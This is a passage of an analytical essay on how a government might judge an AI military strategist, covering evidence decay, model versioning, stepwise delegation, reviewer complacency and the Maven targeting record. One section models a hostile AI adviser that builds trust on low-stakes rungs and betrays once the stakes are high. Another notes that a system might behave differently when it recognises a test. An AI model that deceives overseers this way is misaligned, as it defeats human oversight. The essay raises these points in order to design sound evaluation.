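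Drones change even faster than shells. Samuel Bendett, an analyst cited by the policy institute CEPA, estimates that each side develops new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. Patt adds that a military radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, and that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks.

Larger changes take longer. Kostiuk and colleagues count eight phases of drone development between 2022 and 2025, or about one every six months. In 2024, forces began using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which made them immune to radio jamming. According to the Lowy Institute, Ukrainian brigades then built cheap interceptor drones to bring them down, and the Russians found ways to counter the interceptors.

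These figures describe devices and tactics. An AI's habits in planning whole campaigns probably become outdated more slowly, because an enemy sees fewer examples of them and may have to reorganise its forces to respond. The figures from Ukraine cannot show how much more slowly.

### Discounting by age

An evaluator can allow for ageing by giving each result a weight of

0.5^(age / half-life).

With a half-life of five years, a campaign counts fully when it ends, half after five years and a quarter after ten. If the AI plans one campaign every five years, its record right after the latest one is worth

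1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

campaigns. This sum never exceeds two, however long the record. By the eve of the next campaign it has fallen to one, and if peace lasts ten years it falls to a half.

The next table gives the highest total a record can ever reach with one campaign every five years. The last column treats that total as a number of straight wins and applies the confidence bound used earlier for undiscounted campaigns.

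| Half-life | Maximum worth of the record | 95% lower bound if the AI always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 campaigns | 5% |
| 2 years | 1.2 campaigns | 8% |
| 5 years | 2 campaigns | 22% |
| 10 years | 3.4 campaigns | 42% |
| 20 years | 6.3 campaigns | 62% |
| 99 years | 29 campaigns | 90% |

If evidence took a century to lose half its value, the AI would need an endless series of victories to show a success rate of at least 90 per cent.

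Even when results arrive steadily and often, their total value levels off at about 1.44 times the number that arrive in one half-life. With a half-life of three months, a record built from one scored forecast a day is never worth more than about 130 current forecasts. To maintain the equivalent of the 440 current forecasts needed to compare two good forecasters, the evaluator would have to score about 305 new questions every three months for as long as the government used the system.

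Bayesian statisticians have a general form of this method, the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out in 2000. Medical researchers use it to borrow information from earlier trials. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ (likelihood of new data) × (likelihood of old data)^a × (original prior)

Old patients count as much as new ones when a is 1, and not at all when a is 0. The half-life rule is a power prior in which each campaign has its own a, set by its age. With a five-year half-life, three wins that are now zero, five and ten years old add 1.75 wins to a Beta(1,1) prior, which raises its mean from 50 to 73 per cent. Without discounting, the mean would be 80 per cent.

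A power prior gives old data less weight but does not correct for bias in the AI's favour. As the record ages, the estimate drifts back towards the initial prior, but an enemy who has adapted may have pushed the true success rate well below that. If Excalibur's success rate fell by the same proportion each week, from 70 to 6 per cent over six weeks, with the same number of shots each week, the plain average at the end would be 26 per cent. Weighting the shots with a half-life of one week would still give 12 per cent, twice the true rate.

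Luttwak's argument also suggests that victories should lose weight faster than defeats, because an enemy who has lost to a plan has more reason to change than one who has beaten it. An old defeat should keep most of its weight until the developers show that they have fixed its cause.

### Estimating the half-life

There are too few real campaigns to measure the half-life of the evidence they provide, so the evaluator has to estimate it from something that happens more often. One way is to freeze a copy of the AI and have a team of opponents study it and play against it every week. If the frozen copy starts by winning 70 per cent of games against opponents who would otherwise win half, and wins 60 per cent eight weeks later, its advantage has halved in eight weeks. This estimate applies to opponents with that much access to the AI, and a real enemy would usually have less.

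The evaluator can also estimate the half-life from a long series of wargames or forecasts, by testing several values and keeping the one that best predicts each later result from the earlier ones. This needs no theory about why the record ages, but it assumes that the future will change as fast as the past did. A peacetime series could be a poor guide to how fast things change in the first month of a war.

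If two independent causes each make evidence lose value at a steady rate, their rates add. Suppose opponents' adaptation alone would give the evidence a half-life of two years, and new weapons alone would give it five. The combined half-life h is then about 1.4 years, since 1/h = 1/2 + 1/5.

Any estimate of the half-life will be rough, so the evaluator should report conclusions for several half-lives. The half-life also affects how long a trial should last. If a year-long trial produces evidence with a half-life of three months, its results are worth, on average, only about a third of their original value on the day it ends.

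### Passing a record to a new version

Leading developers release new models every few months. If the government adopts one every four months and fights one campaign every five years, it will go through 15 versions between campaigns. Most versions will never plan a campaign, and none will plan more than one. The AI strategist can have a record in real war only if some of each version's record counts toward the next.

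A new version of a system should not automatically inherit the old version's track record, as an American bomb shows. The GBU-39 was very accurate when dropped from aircraft. A new version had the same explosive part but was launched from the ground, so it reached its target in a different way. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that this version was ineffective by comparison. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that a weapon adapted for ground launch had failed for several reasons, including jamming. He did not name the weapon, but an analyst told Defense One that it was very likely the ground-launched GBU-39.

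The evaluator can start by giving the old and new versions of an AI strategist the same scenarios and comparing their orders. This is possible even if the reasons for the plans are opaque, because the orders specify which forces go where and when. Suppose the old version wins 70 per cent of campaigns, and the new one proposes a materially different plan in 20 per cent of scenarios. Where the plans match, their chances of success should match too. The new version's overall win rate must therefore lie between 50 and 90 per cent, provided the scenarios are representative and the evaluator has judged correctly which differences matter.

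The evaluator can narrow this range by concentrating tests on the scenarios where the versions produce different plans. The evaluator should also test the new version on every situation that led an earlier one to disaster and every trick that opponents have used successfully, because retraining can bring back an old fault. The data feeds, instructions and planning tools around the model need the same comparison, since a change in any of them can alter the plans.

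Comparing overall win rates directly takes more games. Suppose both versions really win 70 per cent of their games, and the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new one is no more than 5 percentage points worse. If the evaluator also accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing a version that is exactly 5 points worse, the comparison needs about 1,040 independent games with each version. Software can play that many, but the result applies only to simulated wars.

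Small losses compound each time a new version replaces the old one. If each version inherits 95 per cent of the previous record, a campaign keeps 46 per cent of its weight after 15 versions. If each inherits 90 per cent, the campaign keeps 21 per cent. Changes in opponents and weapons will have reduced its value further in the meantime. A new version that planned exactly like the old one would inherit the whole record, but it would not be worth adopting.

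The government could keep one version for years, but opponents would then have longer to learn how it behaves. Patt reports that Ukrainian drone units that can reprogram their own software achieve about 50 per cent "efficiency", while those that rely on companies for changes struggle to reach 20 per cent. He does not define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may be better in other ways. Still, the gap suggests that the harm from freezing a system could outweigh the benefit of preserving its record.

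Some evidence is about the developers rather than any one version. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method that has produced 12 improved versions out of 12 has a 13 in 14 chance of improving the next one. Developers who release three versions a year could build that record in four years. But they would have to rely on simulated tests to judge improvement, and the record would be weak evidence about a version built by a new method.

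### What Sims and Mahan learned from Tsushima

A new war should correct an ageing record, but observers can disagree about what it showed. Hoffman and Garrett's *A Break in the Clouds* traces such a disagreement to the Battle of Tsushima. In May 1905 a Russian fleet reached the strait between Japan and Korea after an 18,000-mile voyage, and Admiral Togo's Japanese fleet destroyed it in two days. Twenty-one Russian ships were sunk or scuttled, and the battle killed 4,830 Russians and 177 Japanese.

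Navies were then deciding whether to build battleships that carried only the biggest guns or to keep a mixture of sizes. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the best-known naval theorist of the time, thought Tsushima favoured the mixture. Smaller guns fire faster, and he argued that scoring more hits mattered more than firing heavier shells. William Sims, who later ran the wargames at Newport, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that only hits that pierced armour mattered and that fast ships with big guns could score them at long range. President Theodore Roosevelt hesitated, then sided with Sims in 1906 and approved an all-big-gun battleship.

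Even an eyewitness account did not settle which guns had mattered most. Captain William Pakenham of the Royal Navy watched the battle from a Japanese battleship and reported that, next to 12-inch guns, the smaller ones might as well have been "peashooters". Lieutenant Commander Newton McCully, an American attaché who had been with the Russians but did not see the battle, concluded that the volume of fire from guns of 8 inches and below had been the key. Hoffman and Garrett note that the American strategists' interpretations stayed close to their prewar beliefs. The British Admiralty used Pakenham's praise of big guns and ignored his doubts about controlling their fire centrally.

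The result alone could not show which theory was right, because both predicted a Japanese victory. Suppose Sims's theory gave such a victory an 80 per cent chance and Mahan's gave it 75 per cent. An observer who had thought the two theories equally likely should then have raised the probability of Sims's only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Togo's crews were also better trained than the exhausted Russians, which could explain the victory under either theory.

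Torpedoes led to another disagreement. The Japanese fired about 370 in the war and scored 17 hits, or fewer than one in 20. McCully decided that torpedo boats were not worth their cost. The Japanese blamed poor tactics and slow torpedoes, and spent decades improving both. In 1942 their torpedoes helped to sink Allied cruisers off Guadalcanal. The hit rate was a fair measure of the weapon in 1905, but it did not show whether the weapon could be improved.

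Observers of Ukraine face similar problems. Sea drones and missiles have destroyed much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Some analysts attribute this to the ships' age and poor maintenance. Hoffman and Garrett reply that the attackers were also inexperienced and used improvised weapons, which will improve. On land, CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* warns that much of the data on drones comes from drone units, which are competing for resources. It also suggests that drones may never again dominate as they did in 2022–23, because defences are improving quickly. An evaluator using this war to update an AI strategist's simulations would have to choose between such readings.

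### Testing how fast the AI adapts

Hoffman and Garrett took their title from Michael Howard, who compared armed forces in peacetime to a navigator sailing through fog. A small war is a break in the clouds that lets the navigator check the ship's position, but Howard called it "always a doubtful fix". In his lecture *Military Science in an Age of Peace*, published in 1974, he accepted that armed forces would probably enter the next war with the wrong doctrine, but argued that what mattered was their capacity to get it right quickly once the war began. Peacetime study had the more modest task of keeping the doctrine from being too badly wrong.

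On this view, an evaluator should care less about how often the AI strategist has won than about how fast it recovers when its plans stop working. Howard's argument depends on having time to recover. The US Navy took almost two years to fix its torpedoes and still won the war, but a country that loses its army in the first two weeks, or faces nuclear escalation, may not get the chance to try a second plan.

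The secret torpedo change proposed earlier would test this recovery. The evaluator should also record how close the AI's win rate gets to its old level, since changing plans quickly doesn't help if the new plan is worse.

How fast a planner can react depends partly on the size of the change. Suppose a method's success rate falls from 70 per cent to 6 per cent, as Excalibur's did. Three or four results are usually enough to make the odds 20 to one that something has changed. LaPlante said soldiers at war will try a failing weapon three times and then throw it aside. The rule is sensible because a weapon that works 70 per cent of the time fails three times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time.

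If the success rate instead falls from 70 to 40 per cent, reaching the same confidence takes about 16 results on average. No government can wait for 16 campaigns, so the AI would have to learn from smaller events, such as whether each day's advance reached its objective. With one such result a day, it would need more than two weeks to recognise the change and start looking for a better plan.

The evaluator should therefore include some series in which nothing changes, to catch an AI that changes its approach too readily. An AI that wins 70 per cent of its games, but switches whenever it loses two in a row, has about an even chance of abandoning a tested approach that still works for an untested one within ten games.

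## Handing over authority in steps

Governments promote military officers gradually, and they could do the same with an AI strategist. Under graduated delegation, the system starts with very little authority and gets more only if it performs well. This limits the harm from early mistakes while building a track record. But that record helps a government decide whether to trust the system in a war only if performance on small tasks predicts performance in a campaign.

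### A ladder with five rungs

The conditions below are examples. A government should fix its own before the system starts.

| Rung | Evidence it yields | Condition for moving up | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI plans alongside the staff, and nobody uses its plans | Feasibility errors and scored forecasts, from real situations | Fewer serious errors than the staff, and forecasts at least as good | Errors return, or a new version arrives; the system goes back to simulations |
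| 2. Commanders see the AI's advice and may take it | Results of staffs with and without the advice | Staffs do better with the advice | Staffs do worse with it, or stop finding faults planted in it |
| 3. The AI runs low-stakes tasks, such as supply convoys, and people can veto its orders | Results of the AI's own decisions | 300 decisions in a row without a serious error, counting those that people vetoed | Serious errors become more common than the staff's |
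| 4. The AI plans a limited operation, such as a raid or an evacuation | Results against a real enemy | The much higher standard for a full campaign | An unlawful order, a disaster, or an enemy response the plan had ruled out |
| 5. The AI plans a theatre campaign | One result, perhaps years later | None | The campaign misses checkpoints agreed beforehand, and the staff takes over |

The first step requires few resources and uses real military intelligence. Because commanders carry out the staff's plan, this step can test the AI's forecasts about the enemy's position and strength, but not whether the AI's plan would have won.

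At the second step, commanders will mostly take advice they already agree with. Comparing results when they took the advice with results when they ignored it would therefore reflect the commanders' judgement as much as the AI's. A fairer test is to give the advice to a randomly chosen half of the staffs. If the advice raises the success rate on routine tasks from 60 to 70 per cent, the evaluator needs about 360 tasks in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

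The third rung can make the AI look better than it is if the evaluator ignores vetoes. Suppose 10 per cent of its orders are bad and reviewers stop nine out of ten of those. About 1 per cent of the orders that go out are then bad, but that figure measures the AI and its reviewers together, and without the reviewers it would be 10 per cent.

Reducing the AI's authority should require less evidence than expanding it, because the people who promoted the system will be tempted to explain away its failures. The staff can take authority back only while they can still do the work, so officers have to keep planning even after the AI takes over some of their tasks.

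### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have granted permission in steps like these for decades. If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the plane has to reach an airport on the other. American rules therefore kept these planes within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration then allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and, on some North Pacific flights, 207 in 2000 (FAA 2007, final rule).

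Each type of aircraft and engine normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service to qualify. It must also keep its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns below a limit set out in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and this limit tightens with distance. The last column below estimates the chance that the second engine also fails during the diversion. The estimate is the limit multiplied by the length of the diversion, assuming that the two failures are independent.

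| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

Planes could therefore fly further from an airport without adding to the risk of each diversion. Airlines had to qualify separately, and normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before they could fly 180-minute routes. Twin-engine flights under these rules grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

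The count of shutdowns alone would be fairly weak evidence. An engine that exactly meets the 180-minute limit would have five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, but five shutdowns could also come from an engine with twice that rate. The agency therefore makes manufacturers investigate the shutdowns and correct any cause they find. Developers of an AI strategist would find this harder, since they may not be able to tell why an opaque plan failed.

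The agency also lowers limits. In April 2018 it cut the limit from 330 to 140 minutes for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines (AIN, 2018). Those engines had failed several times in a year, and Rolls-Royce had warned that running one at high thrust for a long time might make it fail before a diverted plane could land.

For the Boeing 777, the agency accepted tests in place of a service record. A manufacturer using this method has to show that a new aircraft lacks the faults of its earlier designs, and has to fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine. A government with no wars to learn from would probably find it harder to test an AI strategist this way. The aircraft manufacturers knew how earlier engines had failed, and a test flight puts nearly the same demands on an engine as a flight with passengers.

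### From simulated to live air combat

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software could fly it. AI developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went from simulated dogfights to flying this aircraft in less than three years, according to the agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The AI first flew it in December 2022 and, according to DefenseScoop (2024), had its first live contest against a crewed fighter in September 2023.

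Live flights let the developers check how far the simulator differed from reality. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Two pilots sat in the cockpit but never had to take over, according to Defense News (2024).

If the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would rule out only takeover rates above 13 per cent per flight. Because the software kept changing, the flights show even less about the final version. The lack of takeovers also measures safety, not skill at fighting. Officials declined to say how often the AI had beaten the human pilot and said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely, so rivals and outside evaluators learned little.

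### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used a stepwise approach for AI that prescribes medicine. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a system made by Nolla Health could issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. If the first 100 patients produce no serious error, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent. If there is still none after 500, the rate is probably below 0.6 per cent.

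An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows why the first stage matters. Before the launch, the company's data showed its AI matching doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew. A government that had relied on the first figure would have expected fewer than one disagreement in 100 and found nine, although the two figures may not measure the same thing, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

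### Why a campaign may be different

An AI strategist given more authority faces new kinds of decision, whereas an airliner allowed to fly 180 minutes from an airport instead of 120 faces the same danger for longer. Convoy planning and air defence have clear aims and quick feedback. A campaign also raises questions such as whether to bomb a target inside a nuclear-armed neighbour, or which peace terms would be worth another month of fighting, and a record of thousands of well-run convoys includes no examples of either.

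Suppose that, across many AI systems, skill at logistics and skill at managing escalation have a correlation of 0.3. This figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. A system two standard deviations above average at logistics, which puts it in the top 2 or 3 per cent, would on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above average at managing escalation. It would still have about a one in four chance of being worse than average at managing escalation.

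The top step also cannot be divided into smaller ones. A doctor can let an AI treat one patient, but a government cannot count on keeping an invasion small enough to serve as a trial, because a limited operation stays limited only if the enemy also wants it to. The government could let the AI plan only the first week of a war, but the staff would then have to fight from whatever position that week had created. The pilots in the X-62A could have taken back the controls in flight, whereas officers who take over a failing campaign may find half the army stranded across a river.

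### An adviser who waits for higher stakes

Economists have studied when a good record in small matters justifies trust in larger ones. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision-maker who repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend with the same aims or an enemy with opposite aims. After each decision, the decision-maker finds out whether the advice was true. The enemy therefore tells the truth for a while to build a reputation, then lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing that reputation.

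A simplified version shows what this does to a ladder. Suppose a hostile adviser can betray the government once and gains an amount equal to the stakes at the time. It values a gain one rung later at a fraction d of the same gain now. It will wait if

d × (stakes on the next rung) > stakes on this rung.

If d is 0.9, the adviser waits whenever the next rung's stakes are more than 11 per cent higher. The stakes on any realistic military ladder rise much faster than that, so the adviser behaves perfectly until the theatre campaign. A friendly adviser would also behave well on the first four rungs, so good behaviour there does not help tell the two apart. An evaluator who began 95 per cent sure the system was friendly should still be 95 per cent sure on reaching the top rung.

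Joel Watson reached more hopeful conclusions in *Starting Small and Renewal* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). He studied two partners who let the stakes of their relationship grow over time, each unsure whether the other would exploit them. Partners who want to cooperate can succeed even if they are very suspicious at first, provided they start small enough. Bad partners tend to reveal themselves early, when betrayal does the victim little harm.

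This works only if the stakes grow slowly enough that a bad partner gains little by waiting. In the simplified version, with d at 0.9, raising the stakes from 1 to 1,000 would take 66 steps. The government can reduce the number of steps by making it less certain that the system will stay in use. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will retire the system before the next step, d falls to about 0.5, the stakes can double each time, and ten steps are enough. However, the next version might share the old one's aims, in which case waiting would still serve those aims. It may also be impossible to split the last step, from a raid to a war, into smaller ones.

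An AI strategist with a fault that appears only when nuclear weapons are involved would also pass the early steps, even if it is not hostile. So would one that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Gradual trust works only if the small tasks require the same abilities as the large ones and the system has no reason or tendency to change its behaviour as the stakes rise. Mistakes must also be found before the next promotion and be small enough to survive. Aircraft engines meet these conditions fairly well. An AI that schedules convoys may meet them too, if the government promotes it only to larger convoys.

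### Vetoes that people stop using

The middle steps depend on people who can stop a bad order, and people get worse at this when the system is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers did two tasks of a simulated flight by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. When the software's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. They did much better when watching the software was their only job, but staff officers in a war will usually have other work to do at the same time.

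Rare faults are also harder to see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. The total number of missed tools still fell, because there were fewer to miss. An AI strategist that improves can likewise make a headquarters safer overall while its reviewers get worse at spotting its faults. This becomes dangerous if the AI then deteriorates, or an enemy learns to deceive it, because the reviewers will be out of practice.

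The evaluator can measure how often reviewers catch faults by planting faulty plans among the real ones and removing any that the reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of faults on average would catch 15 or fewer of 20 planted faults only about 4 per cent of the time, so a score that low is a reasonable trigger for reducing the AI's authority by one step. The test covers only faults that a reviewer could in principle see, such as a fuel shortage, and not errors in an opaque plan's reasoning about the enemy.

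Lack of time can also make a veto meaningless. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who warns that operators using AI targeting systems have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate.

### What the Iran war showed about Maven

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest recent case of AI being used in real operations. O'Connor reports that Maven, the Palantir system that NATO also uses, helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, the American commander was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

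Although this was far more than a limited operation, AI had only a narrow role in it. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets, help to rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for a strike. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. He reports that such models were not yet capable of suggesting strategies. The war is therefore evidence about finding and striking targets quickly, but it did not test an AI strategist, so the failure to win cannot count against one. Feldstein makes the related point that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

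### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a toll of at least 175 people. US military investigators preliminarily found that the United States had fired the missile. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation.

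Accounts of the AI's role differ. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people, saying that the site was probably on a list analysts had built over decades and that human reviewers had missed signs of the school in satellite images and public records. They thought software was unlikely to have made that mistake. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence. Three sources said officials ignored these warnings for "expediency". O'Connor mentions press reports that also blame "an over-reliance on AI", but does not specify what the AI did.

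These accounts can all be true. Analysts may have built an outdated list, software may have flagged its age, and officers may have trusted the system's output too much to check it. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, also notes that officers are supposed to check outdated targets against data from the agency that analyses satellite images, and that this agency uses Maven. The AI could therefore have failed to point out the school, or nobody may have asked it to look. US Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

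An evaluator cannot score the strike without knowing what the software and the people each did. If the AI proposed the school as a target, the strike is a serious failure on its record. If a person chose the school and the AI never saw it, the strike should not be on the AI's record. If software gave a correct warning that people overrode, the case counts in the software's favour and against the headquarters.

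Secrecy also biases which cases outsiders hear about, so a record built from what governments choose to announce would make almost any system look good. In March, less than two weeks into the war, the head of Central Command publicly praised AI tools for speeding up decisions, but the findings on Minab were still secret in late November.

To make such operations useful as evidence, the military would have to log what the AI recommended before anyone changed it, who accepted or overrode the recommendation, and what the strike hit. Reviewers with security clearance could then score the AI and its users separately. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm quoted by O'Connor, considers this kind of follow-up more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A log of 13,000 strikes would be a large sample for judging targeting, but it would come from one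 war against one enemy.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may catch more outdated files. But if officers skipped the earlier warnings to save time, more warnings will help only if they block a strike until somebody has dealt with them.

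## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to execute a plan

An AI strategist may do well at every earlier step and then, in a real war, propose a plan that nobody can understand. The government has to decide whether to execute it, probably with mixed evidence and little time. Before it sees the plan, the government should decide how much evidence it will require, because a government that badly wants to act may lower its standard to fit the evidence it has.

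### Setting the bar

The AI's plan has to beat the best human plan available that day, which officers may have written with software to check fuel and timings. A plan with a 55 per cent chance of winning is attractive if the staff's best plan has a 40 per cent chance, but not if it has 65. If the government could avoid the war, it should compare that option too.

Suppose the staff's plan would win 60 per cent of the time. The AI's plan would win 70 per cent of the time if the AI really is the better planner, but only 45 per cent if it isn't. If p is the probability that the AI is better, its plan has a chance of winning of

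0.45 + 0.25p,

which exceeds 0.60 only when p is above 60 per cent. That is the bar. Opacity can raise it, because officers who don't understand a plan will struggle to repair it when it goes wrong. If this lowers the 45 per cent to 35, the bar rises to 71 per cent.

The government could also wait for more tests. Suppose p is 50 per cent, so the government would currently use the staff's plan and have a 60 per cent chance of winning. A perfect test would show which planner was better and raise that chance to 65 per cent. Waiting for it makes sense only if the delay, which might let the enemy dig in, would lower the chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. Real tests are imperfect, so they justify less delay.

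Some steps in a plan can be reversed, and these need less evidence. An army can move its bridging equipment towards a river and bring it back, but it can't easily bring back half its tanks from the far bank. The government could therefore begin the preparations on weaker evidence and require the full standard of evidence only for the crossing. However, the enemy may react to the preparations, and pausing before the crossing may ruin a plan that depends on timing. The evaluator should therefore test the plan with its pauses included.

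### When the plan that wins more often is the wrong choice

The bar so far counts only wins and losses. Suppose the government considers a catastrophe, such as nuclear escalation, 50 times as bad as an ordinary defeat.

| Outcome | Loss | Chance with the staff's plan | Chance with the AI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 0 | 60% | 70% |
| Ordinary defeat | 1 | 39.5% | 28% |
| Catastrophe | 50 | 0.5% | 2% |
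| Expected loss | | 0.645 | 1.28 |

The AI's plan wins more often but has twice the expected loss. It is the worse choice whenever a catastrophe is more than about 7.7 times as bad as an ordinary defeat. More evidence that the AI usually wins would not change this, since the calculation already assumes that it does.

A win record cannot show that catastrophes are rare enough either, since it would take about 600 campaigns without a catastrophe to show a rate below 0.5 per cent. Reviewers can instead look for ways the plan could end in catastrophe. Even if they can't follow the reasoning behind the plan, they can see from the orders whether it calls for bombing a rival's nuclear command posts or putting a whole army beyond a single bridge. The government can forbid those moves and ask for a new plan. If the new plan wins only 66 per cent of the time but has a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe,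 its expected loss is 0.585, lower than the staff's.

The figure of 50 is a value judgment, so no test can supply it. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which sets how much each outcome is worth. The AI may predict the 2 per cent, but political leaders have to choose the figure of 50, and they should do so before they know which plan it favours.

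### Combining the evidence

The evaluator has to turn the evidence into a probability that the AI is better before comparing it with the bar. The usual method is to start with prior odds and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the AI is better, divided by the chance of seeing it if the AI is not.

The numbers in this example are all invented. The last column shows what happens if the forecasts and replays add nothing.

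| Evidence | How an evaluator might defend the figure | Odds or ratio | Probability if all the evidence counts | Probability if forecasts and replays add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One in five earlier planning tools beat staffs in independent trials | 1 to 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Wargames | 75% of better planners would reach the pass mark, and 25% of others | 3 | 43% | 43% |
| Forecasts | 60% of better planners would outscore the staff, and 30% of others | 2 | 60% | 43% |
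| Limited operations | Three successes in three, where better planners succeed 80% of the time and others 70% | 1.5 | 69% | 53% |
| Replays | 90% of better planners would produce a sound plan, and 75% of others | 1.2 | 73% | 53% |

At 73 per cent, the AI's plan exceeds the 60 per cent threshold and has a 63 per cent chance of winning. At 53 per cent, it falls below the threshold and has a 58 per cent chance of winning, so the government should use the staff's plan.

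Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something the others do not. If the replays use the same simulator as the wargames, an error that favoured the AI in the wargames will favour it again in the replays, so the replays' ratio should be close to 1. The forecasts' ratio should be 1 if skill at forecasting is unrelated to skill at planning. The evaluator could defend a higher ratio for the forecasts if the experiment proposed earlier shows that better forecasters also win more wargames.

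The wargames' ratio depends mainly on the 25 per cent, which is the chance that a planner no better than the staff would pass anyway. Even if every better planner passed, the ratio would be only 4. Playing more games does not reduce the 25 per cent if the simulator favours the AI. To estimate it, the evaluator could enter planners with known faults, such as ignoring fuel, and count how many pass.

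To judge an AI strategist by its limited operations, we need a fair estimate of how often ordinary planners succeed, since a strong force may win most raids whoever plans them. In the replays, leakage helps good and bad planners alike. If 90 per cent of each group would produce a sound plan, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the replays don't help tell a good planner from a bad one.

The starting odds affect the result as much as any test. With all the evidence counted, an evaluator who began at 1 to 9 would end at 55 per cent, and one who began at even odds would end at 92. Evidence also weakens with age, so if the wargames are one half-life old, their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7 and the 73 per cent becomes 61. The evaluator should show the government this whole range.

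### Doubts about whether war suits AI

Some scholars doubt that AI could be good enough at strategy for any of this to matter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI needs good data and clear judgment, and that war may lack both. Their 2020 essay places logistics among the tasks that suit automation, and strategy and command among those where people have the advantage. It puts planning in between, as work that people and machines share, with people guiding and auditing the machine, though people cannot fully audit an opaque plan.

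Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about data still holds for wars, which remain few and badly recorded. It is weaker as a limit on what AI can do, because systems in 2026 practically tie with professional forecasters on new political and economic events, so skill learned from other material evidently carries over to situations with no exact precedent. But those forecasting questions rarely involve an enemy trying to deceive the forecaster. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected a clever adversary to respond to good AI by changing the problem, as Russian forces did when they jammed GPS-guided Excalibur shells.

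Their case for human judgment has held up better. In Chupilkin's experiment, one added sentence cut language models' average willingness to start a war by almost two thirds. A government should not leave the question of how much peace is worth to a system whose answer depends so much on the wording.

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the stronger claim that command requires abduction (inferring a plausible explanation for something unexpected), while machine learning relies on induction (extending patterns from past cases). They consider the two kinds of logic so different that more data or computing power cannot make induction a substitute for abduction.

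Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, offer evidence for this view from a US Army War College exercise in July 2025, in which students had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did the AI, which used GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf treat the AI's omission as a failure of abduction. But the students did not mention Taiwan either, so the exercise does not show that people have an ability the AI lacks. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

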